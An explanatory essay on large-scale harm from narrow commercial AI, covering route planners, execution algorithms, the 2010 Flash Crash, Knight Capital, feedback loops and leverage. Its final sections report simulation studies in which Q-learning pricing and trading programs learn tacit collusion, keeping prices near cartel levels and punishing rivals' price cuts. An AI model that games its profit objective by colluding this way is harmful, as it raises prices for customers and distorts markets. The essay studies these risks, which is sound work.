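# Safety risks of narrow, non-agentic commercial AI systems in high-stakes domains

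## What narrow and non-agentic mean, and what counts as a catastrophe

Narrow AI systems do one kind of task. Commercial examples include route planners, trading algorithms and the risk scores that hospitals use to pick patients for extra care. People rely on them in high-stakes domains such as finance, transport, health and energy, where an error can kill people or lose very large sums of money. Most of these systems have no plans of their own. They take in data, compute an answer or a fixed kind of action, and repeat the process. Much of the debate about catastrophe from AI concerns far more general and independent systems, so it isn't obvious how much of it applies to narrow ones.

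### Two everyday systems

Google Maps is an example of a route planner whose workings Google has described in some detail. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) lists its inputs: live location data from the phones of people already driving, a history of typical speeds on each road, the size and surface of the road, official data on speed limits, tolls and closures, and drivers' reports of accidents. At the time, people were driving over a billion kilometres a day with the app.

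A model uses these inputs to predict how long each stretch of road will take. Lange and Perez (2020) explain in *Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks* that the model represents the road network as a graph, with a node for each road segment and a link between segments that follow one another or meet at a junction. Training adjusts the model to reduce the error in its predicted travel times. The app then ranks the possible routes by estimated time of arrival. It gives the driver a recommended route and an arrival time, and the driver decides whether to act on them. Daniel (2026) writes in *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini* that the 2026 version also displays trade-offs between routes, such as a longer trip with less traffic or a faster one with a toll.

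The trading example is an execution algorithm, which a fund uses when it wants to buy or sell more than the market can comfortably absorb at once. According to *Algorithmic Trading* (2026), a consultancy's slide deck, the input is a large "parent order" together with limits: a time horizon, a range of acceptable prices, a maximum share of the market's trading volume, a list of permitted trading venues. Live data on prices and volumes also flow in. The algorithm cuts the parent order into small "child orders" and sets the size, moment, type and venue of each one so as to keep the total cost of execution low against some benchmark. For a sale, the simplest version of that cost is

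C = Σ qᵢ (p₀ − pᵢ)

where p₀ is the benchmark price, qᵢ is the number of shares in child order i, and pᵢ is the price that order obtained. A fund that sells 1,000 shares at an average of $49.90 against a benchmark of $50 has paid $100. Part of the cost is market impact, the amount by which the fund's own selling pushes the price down.

Nobody approves the child orders one by one. The British financial regulator, the FCA, defines *algorithmic trading* in its glossary as trading in which an algorithm sets the parameters of orders with "limited or no human intervention". This legal definition excludes software that only routes orders to a venue. A driver has to act on the route planner's output, whereas the trading algorithm's output is already an action in the market.

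### Objective, proxy, externality, feedback loop

A system's **objective** is the quantity its builders designed or trained it to maximize or minimize. The execution algorithm's objective is cost. The route planner has two objectives: prediction error during training, and arrival time when the app ranks routes.

A **proxy** is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Arrival time, for example, is a decent proxy for a good journey, but a driver may also care about safety, fuel or a quiet road. Google's app also takes road surface into account and is less likely to recommend gravel or mud roads. A proxy can also have a proxy of its own. Lange and Perez report that they trained their model on a weighted sum of several error measures because this generalized better to new data. That sum was therefore a proxy for accurate arrival times, which were a proxy for good journeys.

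An **externality** is a harm to people who neither own nor use the system. For example, a planner harms residents when it sends through traffic down their street. The execution algorithm's objective includes market impact, but only the part that its own client pays. If its sales also depress the price for a pension fund selling that afternoon, C does not include the fund's loss.

A **feedback loop** occurs when a system's output changes the conditions it next responds to. Cars that follow a planner's recommendation change the speeds that the planner measures a few minutes later, and an execution algorithm responds to prices and volumes that its own orders have just changed. None of these four terms implies a bug, because a system can do what its objective specifies while the proxy diverges from what people wanted and the externality grows.

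A **narrow system** is one built for a single kind of task, however well it performs that task. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, is narrow. This definition draws on a distinction by Morris and colleagues, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adopt in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or a limited set of them, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new ones.

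### Agency comes in degrees

A **non-agentic system** computes an answer or a fixed kind of action and does not form and pursue plans of its own. This category can't be sharp because no definition of an agent is widely accepted, as *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed agents, notes. Under a standard textbook definition that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. By that definition, both the execution algorithm and a thermostat are agents.

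A more useful approach is to ask how much agency a system has, and of what sort. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that raise it, especially in combination:

- underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no human in between;
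- goal-directedness: it behaves as if designed to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts over a long horizon.

The route planner is goal-directed, since it searches for the quickest route, and it looks perhaps an hour ahead. Its directness is low because, although many people simply follow its advice, the driver can ignore it. For this reason, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, chose Google Maps as his example of "tool AI", which LessWrong explains as AI that serves as a tool and has no goal-seeking behaviour of its own.

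The execution algorithm is far more direct. It also has a little of the fourth characteristic, because what it sells now affects what it must sell later. But it can only place, change or cancel orders, a person gives it the parent order, and it must stay within any time and price limits someone has set.

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps and chooses those steps itself. Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest, including deciding which papers matter. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) draws a similar distinction, describing agentic systems as acting towards a goal without pre-defined behavioural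 scripts.

Chan and colleagues do not count a system as agentic just because it works without supervision. Many factory robots run for long periods with no operator, but they only do what the production line needs, so on their account the robots are autonomous but not agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead treat autonomy as one of four components of agency, along with efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality, and rate each from 0 to 5. The disagreement is mostly about words, but the second scheme has the advantage of showing that a system can be close to narrow and still be far from non-agentic. Waymo's self-driving car, for example, scores only 2 for generality, since all it does is drive, but 4 on each of the other three components.

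Their treatment of efficacy matters most for everyday products. They contrast a financial adviser program that only recommends trades with one that executes them, which is much like the difference between the route planner and the execution algorithm. A program that only recommends can still score well above zero, because the efficacy score combines how much a system changes its environment with the type of environment, which can be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that every effect passes through a human being. A system with comprehensive influence in a mediated environment scores 4, the same as Waymo's car. A planner that shifted a whole city's traffic into a new settled pattern would arguably meet their description of intermediate influence, which scores 3, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, when it can operate a computer. They offer the matrix as a heuristic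 and do not score a route planner themselves. Still, it shows that a system that only gives advice can have large effects when very many people take the advice.

Products also move along these scales over time. In March 2026 Google added a conversational assistant to Maps, built on its Gemini language models, that plans itineraries and lets users book restaurants. Navigation is still advice to a driver, but the app is now more general and somewhat more agentic than the one Lau described.

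Chan and colleagues insist that attributing agency to a system does not shift any responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it. This applies to every degree of agency. Some people may be tempted to think otherwise when a trading algorithm has just lost a great deal of money, though nobody is with a route planner.

### A scale of harm

Whether narrow systems can cause a catastrophe depends heavily on the definition, and published definitions differ by several orders of magnitude in how much harm they require.

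California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, has the lowest prominent threshold for a catastrophe. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes it as the first of its kind in the United States. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The number of people is a political choice, and it changed while the bill was being drafted. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version has more than 100 people in the same clause, and a later Assembly analysis has 50.

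Academic writing on global risk sets a much higher threshold. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, say that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, would not count as a global catastrophe, while one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, would. They deliberately leave the range in between vague. Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, restates the upper figures as the definition, omitting the vague range. An existential catastrophe is more severe still, and means the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic reduction in its quality of life.

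| Level | Where the line falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to individuals | One person or a few | A fatal car crash |
| Large-scale harm | Many people or very large sums, through one event or many small ones; no agreed figure | A recession in one country |
| Catastrophic risk under SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | A cyberattack that an advanced model carries out with no meaningful human oversight |
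| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | Somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or between $10 billion and $10 trillion | An influenza pandemic |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of quality of life | Human extinction |

The upper threshold for a global catastrophe is 200,000 times the statutory one in deaths and 10,000 times in money. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people would be 200 times California's threshold and still too small for Bostrom and Cirkovic's. The word "catastrophic" is therefore informative only when its threshold is stated, since two people could agree on every fact about trading algorithms and still disagree about whether they could be catastrophic if one used California's threshold and the other used Bostrom and Cirkovic's.

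SB 53 also requires a single incident, and that condition does a lot of work. Suppose that a defect in some widely used product killed one person a week. After a year 52 people would be dead, more than the statute's figure, and no incident would have come anywhere near it. Harm of this type is **accumulative harm**: large-scale harm that builds up from many small harms and not from one event. Bostrom and Cirkovic's framework has room for it. They rank risks by scope, intensity and probability, and among the mildest entries on their chart is the congestion that one extra vehicle causes. Yet they include climate change in the book because of what emissions may do as they accumulate over decades or centuries. (The Californian law would not reach a route planner in any case, since it covers only very large general-purpose models.)

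The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows how hard it can be to classify a real accident. That afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on an American share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reported on their investigation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The firm could have sold the contracts as one block or managed the sale by hand, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports, but it chose an execution algorithm. According to passages of the official findings reprinted by TraderPlanet, the algorithm aimed to trade at 9% of the previous minute's volume "without regard to price or time". In the turmoil that followed, some shares traded at a penny or less and others at $100,000 before prices returned to their earlier levels.

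The $4.1 billion is the value of what the firm sold, not a loss. Paper losses at the worst moment were enormous, but the losses that remained after prices recovered were far smaller, partly because whatever a seller lost on a one-penny trade, the buyer gained. Whether the crash passed a billion-dollar threshold therefore depends on how losses are counted. It was certainly a large-scale harm, because it disrupted a whole market and hit people who had nothing to do with the original sale, but it was not a global catastrophe by any reasonable measure.

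### The questions at issue

There is therefore little doubt that a narrow, non-agentic system can contribute to large-scale harm. People disagree about how large that harm could be, and whether such systems could contribute to harm on that scale without anything that counts as planning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think highly specialised systems are unlikely to have systemic effects across several sectors. That is a reasonable default, but a market or a power grid is a single sector on which most others depend.

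If these systems are unsafe because their objectives omit what people care about, building human values into them might make them safe. But it might be enough to limit what they can do, for example with the kind of price limit that the 2010 algorithm lacked.

The last question is whether regulators and safety researchers should treat everyday deployments as sources of large-scale harm or as ordinary products with ordinary defects. The evidence on all these questions is uneven. Some comes from accidents with systems in use, some comes from simulations, and much is conjecture about systems or conditions that do not yet exist.

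## How automated trading sets off sudden crashes

A share price usually falls because investors learn something bad about the company or the economy, but a fall can also cause further falls. Some investors have bought with borrowed money and must sell when prices drop. Others have placed stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Their selling lowers the price again, which triggers more selling. This happened long before computers, but automated trading makes it happen faster, and often nobody is deciding whether to continue.

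### A model of the loop

Let x be the initial fall in price and g the further fall that each unit of fall causes. A fall of x then causes a second fall of gx, which causes a third of g²x, and so on. As long as g is below 1, the total is

x + gx + g²x + g³x + … = x / (1 − g)

so the feedback multiplies the initial fall by 1/(1 − g).

| g | Initial fall multiplied by | A 2% fall becomes |
|---|---|---|
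| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40% |
| 1 or more | no limit | whatever the price is when something stops it |

The multiplier rises slowly when g is small and very fast as g approaches 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 makes little difference, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the size of the crash. At g = 1, each round of selling lowers the price as much as the one before. At g = 1.2, the rounds grow, so a 2% fall leads to a 2.4% fall and then a 2.88% fall. The price then keeps falling until buyers decide it is far too low, sellers have nothing left to sell, or the exchange pauses trading.

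We can think of g as how much people and programs sell in response to a given fall, multiplied by how far the price drops for each unit they sell. The second quantity depends on liquidity, which is roughly how many buy orders are waiting near the current price. If buyers cancel their orders, g rises even if nobody is more eager to sell. So g can change a great deal during a crash, and treating it as a constant is the model's biggest simplification. The model also leaves out time. With g at 0.9, the total fall is ten times the initial one whether each round takes a week or a tenth of a second, but in practice a week gives bargain hunters time to buy.

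### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Markets were already uneasy that day, with a falling euro, a rising gold price and higher expected volatility (SEC and CFTC, 2010). At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the mutual fund company's algorithm began selling its 75,000 E-Mini contracts under its 9%-of-volume rule. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that high-frequency traders, other intermediaries and longer-term buyers absorbed the first sales. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets, also bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

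The algorithm's rule made this worse. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) highlights the official investigators' explanation that the algorithm responded to higher volume by selling faster, even though the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. The algorithm used volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could take. That's reasonable on an ordinary day, but in a panic, volume can be high because traders are passing the same contracts around. Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, calls this "hot potato" volume and argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (2014) that it sped up the sell order.

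Some simple algebra shows how strong this second loop could be. Suppose that B contracts a minute trade for unrelated reasons, the algorithm sells S contracts a minute, and each contract it sells changes hands n times in total. Total volume is then B + nS, and the 9% rule settles at

S = 0.09 (B + nS), which gives S = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09n)

This has the same form as the price model, with 0.09n in place of g. If n is 1, the algorithm sells at about 10% of the unrelated volume, close to what its user presumably intended. If n is 10, it sells at 90% of that volume, about nine times as fast, and if n is 12, its selling keeps accelerating. These values of n are illustrative, but they show how a 9% limit that looks cautious can fail to limit the algorithm's selling.

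High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very often and hold little at any moment. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied how these traders behaved, using records of every regular E-Mini trade during stock-market hours from 3 to 6 May. Over 15,000 accounts traded in that period. The researchers identified accounts that had traded heavily on the first three days while keeping their net positions small, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for about 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself.

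The high-frequency traders had little capacity to absorb a large sale. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, while the sell order was for 75,000. Shortly before the fall ended, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further as they sold. Slower market makers kept theirs until trading paused.

Kirilenko and his co-authors also compared the traders' holdings with prices second by second. On normal days, the high-frequency accounts tended to buy in the seconds when the price rose and sell in the seconds when it fell. They did the same during the crash, with no statistically significant change. I think this is the most important finding about the event for the safety of narrow systems, because it means that programs can behave as they do every day and still add to a crash when the conditions around them change.

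At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange ended the fall in E-Mini futures by pausing trading for five seconds. The safeguard was designed to stop trading if a cascade of stop orders was about to move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed no trades. Prices steadied when trading resumed, then rose, and by 3:08 the E-Mini was almost back where it had been before the drop.

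Estimates of the size of the fall vary with the starting point. The CFTC and SEC staffs put the sudden part at 5–6% within minutes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* gives a drop of 9% and over $1 trillion in lost value, which appears to include losses from earlier that day. Most of the sudden fall reversed within half an hour. Bad news about companies would have kept prices down for longer, so feedback and a lack of buyers probably caused most of the sudden fall.

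Individual shares began to recover later than the futures. According to CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange and published its account four days later, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture. Orders moved to other venues, possibly with fewer buyers. Accenture's shares traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover. CME Group had an interest in showing that its own market wasn't to blame, but the official report also found that many shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from small investors' orders, including stop-loss orders meant to protect them.

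### The dispute over what caused it

The CFTC and SEC staffs treated the mutual fund company's order as the trigger. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in the 2014 version of their study that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants who wanted the same prices. In the final version, they make the narrower claim that the high-frequency traders' behaviour didn't change. Kyle adds in his slides that these traders' holdings were too small either to cause the crash or to prevent it.

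Kirilenko and colleagues summarize several studies that looked for other causes of the crash. Easley, Lopez and O'Hara found signs that market makers were unusually likely to lose money to better-informed traders in the hours before it. Menkveld and Yueshen argued that the normal link between the E-Mini and the main fund tracking the same index may have broken down, so that buyers in one market no longer supported the other. Nanex, a market-data firm, said the large seller never submitted orders for immediate execution. Menkveld and Yueshen's records contradict at least part of this claim, because half of the seller's orders were market orders, which execute at whatever price is available.

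In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home in London, with spoofing, which in his case meant placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, to push the price down. They alleged that his orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May 2010. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016, but his plea doesn't establish how much of the fall he caused.

The timing of the fund company's order is one reason to doubt that it was enough to cause the crash by itself. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* describes regulators' preliminary findings about one firm that sold without buying between 2:32 and 2:51. If this was the same seller, as the starting time suggests, it sold about 40,000 contracts after the pause, more than it had sold before, while prices were recovering. The same kind of selling that had overwhelmed the market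 at 2:45 no longer did so a few minutes later. The order probably triggered the crash, while the scarcity of buyers determined how severe it became.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, nearly destroyed itself in 45 minutes without any such loop. The account in SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the losses to a botched software update. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

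Knight's order router took in parent orders and sent out child orders, much like an execution algorithm. In July 2012 the firm was adding code for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg originally relied on a counter to detect when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

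A technician then copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked. When trading opened on 1 August, the eighth server read the flag the old way, started Power Peg, and kept sending child orders because it could no longer register that the parent orders were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own. Closing out these positions cost it over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute of the malfunction.

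Knight had opportunities to catch the error. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but the firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't linked to anything that could block further orders. When engineers tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those too.

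The Flash Crash involved a destabilizing feedback loop across the market, whereas Knight's system lacked a stabilizing one, the counter that would have ended each order once it was filled. Knight did move prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. But Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so it didn't push the whole market in one direction, and some traders on the other side got better prices than they otherwise would have. Most of the damage fell on Knight itself. Its losses brought it close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company merged with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013.

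Nothing in the SEC's description suggests that the router had learned from data. It was fixed code running in the wrong place, so the Knight case is evidence about automation in general and only indirectly about AI.

### 24 August 2015

Regulators responded to the Flash Crash with new trading halts for individual stocks. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes a pilot scheme from June 2010 and its replacement, "limit up-limit down", which the agency approved in May 2012. The replacement prevents trades in a stock after a large, sudden price move. These rules were in force on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened after bad economic news and a sharp fall in Asian markets.

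SEC staff reconstructed the morning in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the main findings. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of big American companies, opened 5.2% below its previous close. It was down 7.8% by 9:35, had risen past its opening price by 9:40, and closed down 4.2%. Over the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of the companies in the index traded at least 10% below their previous close. Even among the 41 largest companies, 21 fell by 10% or more at some point in the day.

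The events of August 24, 2015 followed a familiar pattern in which trading volume spiked as liquidity fell. In the minutes after the open, volume in the largest companies was more than 400% above normal, while the number of shares on offer or wanted near the current price was over 70% below normal. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found the same combination behind the pauses in exchange-traded funds, which are funds whose shares trade like stocks.

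The new halts went off 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, and 1,058 of those halts affected just 327 exchange-traded products. A popular explanation was that traders could not tell what the funds were worth because many of the underlying stocks hadn't yet opened in New York. This can't be the full explanation, because a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, even though every Nasdaq stock had opened on time.

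The market-wide trading halt never took effect. It required the official S&P 500 index to fall by 7%. That index used prices from each stock's home exchange, and it used Friday's closing price for New York stocks that had not yet opened. It therefore showed a fall of only 5.2%, while funds and futures based on live prices were down by 7% or more.

The fall does not show that the reforms failed. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the American fund industry's trade body, ICI, credits them with moderating the fall and blames the exchanges' uncoordinated rules for reopening after a halt. That seems plausible, though fund companies have reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't fault their products. Even so, after five years of reform, prices could still fall sharply and recover within ten minutes.

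### Episodes since 2024

On 5 August 2024 Japan's Nikkei 225 share index fell by 12.4%, its worst day since 1987, and it regained 10.2% the next day. Most explanations start with a rise in Japanese interest rates and weak American employment figures, which forced investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen to sell assets they had bought with the loans. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, cryptocurrency exchanges closed over $19 billion of their customers' leveraged positions within about a day. The exchanges' software automatically sells a customer's holdings when the collateral becomes too small. This is a nearly pure example of the feedback loop, because each forced sale can lower prices and trigger more forced sales.

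Both episodes involved automated selling, but neither has an established link to AI in the sense of a model that learned its behaviour from data. The lack of an established link is only weak evidence that AI was not involved. The trading records that Kirilenko and his co-authors used identify the account, price, quantity and time of each trade, but not the kind of program that made the decision. A learned model could therefore take part in a crash without being identifiable from such records. If many firms' models came to sell on the same signal, g would rise, but this has not been shown to have happened in either event.

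### From a market crash to an economic one

A banking crisis does much more harm than a sudden stock market crash. After the 2008 banking crisis, American unemployment reached 10%, and people who had never owned a share lost their jobs. But no recession followed when the American stock market fell by over 20% on a single day in October 1987. The difference is mainly due to who bears the losses and how they financed their holdings.

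Leverage, the ratio of an investor's assets to the investor's own money, is the first link. Take a fund that owns $100 of shares, of which it has paid for $10 itself and borrowed the other $90. Its leverage is 10. A 5% fall in price leaves it with $95 of shares and $5 of its own money, so its leverage is now 19. If its lenders insist on 10, it can keep only $50 of shares and must sell $45. In general, investors who hold assets A at leverage L, and who restore that leverage after a small fall x, must sell (L − 1)Ax. If each dollar of sales lowers the price by a fraction k, then

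g = k (L − 1) A

Suppose that such investors own $100 billion of an asset and that each $1 billion of sales lowers its price by 0.05%. At leverage 10, g is 0.45 and the feedback nearly doubles the initial fall. At leverage 20, g is 0.95 and the feedback makes the fall twenty times as large. A trading algorithm might cause the same initial fall in both cases.

The second link is funding. An investor who has borrowed for ten years can wait for prices to recover, but one who must renew loans every day can't, because lenders may refuse as soon as they doubt they'll be repaid. Many of the institutions that got into trouble in 2008 depended on such short-term loans. They sold what they could, which lowered prices for everyone with similar holdings, and their failures or near-failures imposed losses on firms that had lent to them. The damage reaches the wider economy when banks run short of capital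 or funding and lend less to households and businesses.

The crashes described above mostly lacked these links. In 2010 prices recovered within half an hour, so few lenders had time to act on the low prices. Knight was one of the market's biggest brokers, but its loss fell on its owners, and its near failure caused the market little trouble.

The Flash Crash could have been worse if it had begun shortly before the market closed. The day's final prices might then have been the lowest of the crash, and lenders and clearing houses, which guarantee trades, might have demanded more collateral overnight based on those prices. Highly leveraged investors would have had to sell the next morning, when other investors were already frightened. Even so, this would probably have caused an economic crisis only if banks had been among those leveraged investors or had lent heavily to them. No flash crash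 has yet followed this path.

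## How trading and pricing systems learn harmful strategies

Knight's router and the sell algorithm of 2010 followed rules that people had written. Other pricing and trading programs learn their own rules by trial and error, and their builders specify only an objective, usually profit. In simulations, such programs often learn to charge close to what a cartel would, although nobody programmed them to and they exchange no messages. Economists call this algorithmic collusion.

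### Learning from profit alone

Most of the research uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries out actions and repeats the ones that produced good results. For example, two shops might sell similar products and reset their prices at the same moment each period. Each shop's program keeps a table with a row for each state, which here means the pair of prices the two shops charged last period, and a column for each price the program could charge now. The cell Q(s, a) holds an estimate of the immediate and later profits from charging price a in state s.

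After each period, the program updates one cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it chose:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the shop has just earned, s′ is the state it has moved to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in that state's row. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 6. If the shop earns 0.30 and the highest estimate in the next row is 6.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.2), or about 6.03.

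The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks a price at random to gather information, and it does this less often over time.

The rival enters this procedure only through its price, which is one of the two prices that make up the state. The term δ × max Q(s′, a′) makes collusion possible. A price cut may win customers today but lead to a state in which both shops charge little, and the low value of that state lowers the cut's estimated value. So if the rival's program tends to respond to price cuts with its own, a program that maximizes only its own profit can learn to keep its price high.

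### Collusion between simulated shops

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with two identical simulated firms and 15 possible prices. That gives 225 states and 3,375 cells. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning settings, and nearly all of them continued until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Their measure of collusion was the profit gain:

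Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what a firm earns when each firm charges the price that is best for it in that period alone, given the other's price. Monopoly profit is what each would earn if they set prices jointly. Δ measures where profit falls between these two levels, from 0% under competition to 100% under a perfect cartel. It ranged from 70% to 90% across the settings and was about 85% in the most closely studied case. Under the study's demand equation, a firm earns about 0.22 a period at competitive prices and 0.34 at monopoly prices, so a Δ of 85% means a profit of about 0.32.

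High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that had learned badly might also overcharge. Calvano and his co-authors waited until learning had finished, then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, which the researchers called a punishment, and in most cases both prices were back at their old level after five to seven periods. Undercutting was unprofitable overall in more than 95% of cases. Collusion mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, which makes punishment impossible, or reduced δ, the weight on future profits. With δ at 0.35, the profit gain was only 16%.

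Adding competitors weakened the collusion but didn't end it. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Early laboratory experiments with human sellers rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never found it among four. Some later experiments found levels comparable to those of the programs.

### A challenge to the punishment explanation

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market, then switched learning off and tested what the programs had learned. Prices were still high, averaging 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If both firms charge that average, the profit gain is about 87%. A one-period undercut was again unprofitable, in 92% of pairs.

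But in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival also cut its price when the researchers forced a program to *raise* its own, as Epivent and Lambin had found earlier. Punishing a price rise is an odd way to keep prices high, although a rule that reacts to every departure from the usual prices could in theory do it. In about nine pairs out of ten, every possible starting point led back to the same long-run prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and his colleagues had seen nearly the same thing in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs had learned to resume cooperation.

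To test whether the punishment deters deviation, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan each program could have followed against its partner's fixed strategy, including plans that deviate for many periods. The best plan would have raised profits by 17.5% on average, and by 10.4% in five extra pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original study. So although a single undercut is unprofitable, a better-planned sequence of prices would often have raised profits, and the programs never found it because they had stopped experimenting.

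This is good evidence that punishment doesn't hold these prices up, at least for simple Q-learning in this one market. Customers pay the high prices either way, but the mechanism matters for remedies because the high prices depended on the two programs having trained together. When the researchers matched programs from different training runs, with learning still off, the average price fell to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Calvano's group had done the same with learning on. The programs' profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Replacing one firm's program might therefore lower prices only temporarily.

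### Simulated traders

Traders collude by limiting how much they trade. A speculator with good news about an asset wants to buy it, but heavy buying raises the price and reduces profits for everyone with the same news. If all the informed speculators buy less, the price stays further below the asset's true value and they earn more in total.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether Q-learning speculators learn this restraint in a simulated market. The market also has noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but ignore news. A market maker sets the price. It sees only the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, and it tries to keep its pricing errors and its stock of unsold assets small. The speculators learned to collude under a wide range of conditions, in two ways.

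One strategy that trading programs learn resembles the punishment strategy in the pricing studies. They learn it when there is little random trading and many investors ignore news, because they can then tell fairly well from last period's price whether everyone held back. Early in training, aggressive trading earns the most because the other programs are still acting at random. As the random choices fade, all the programs trade aggressively and their profits fall. Occasional experiments then raise their estimates of what cautious trading earns after a moderate price move. Once they all trade cautiously after such moves, price moves stay moderate and the cautious trading continues. After a large price move, the programs return to aggressive trading, which works as a punishment.

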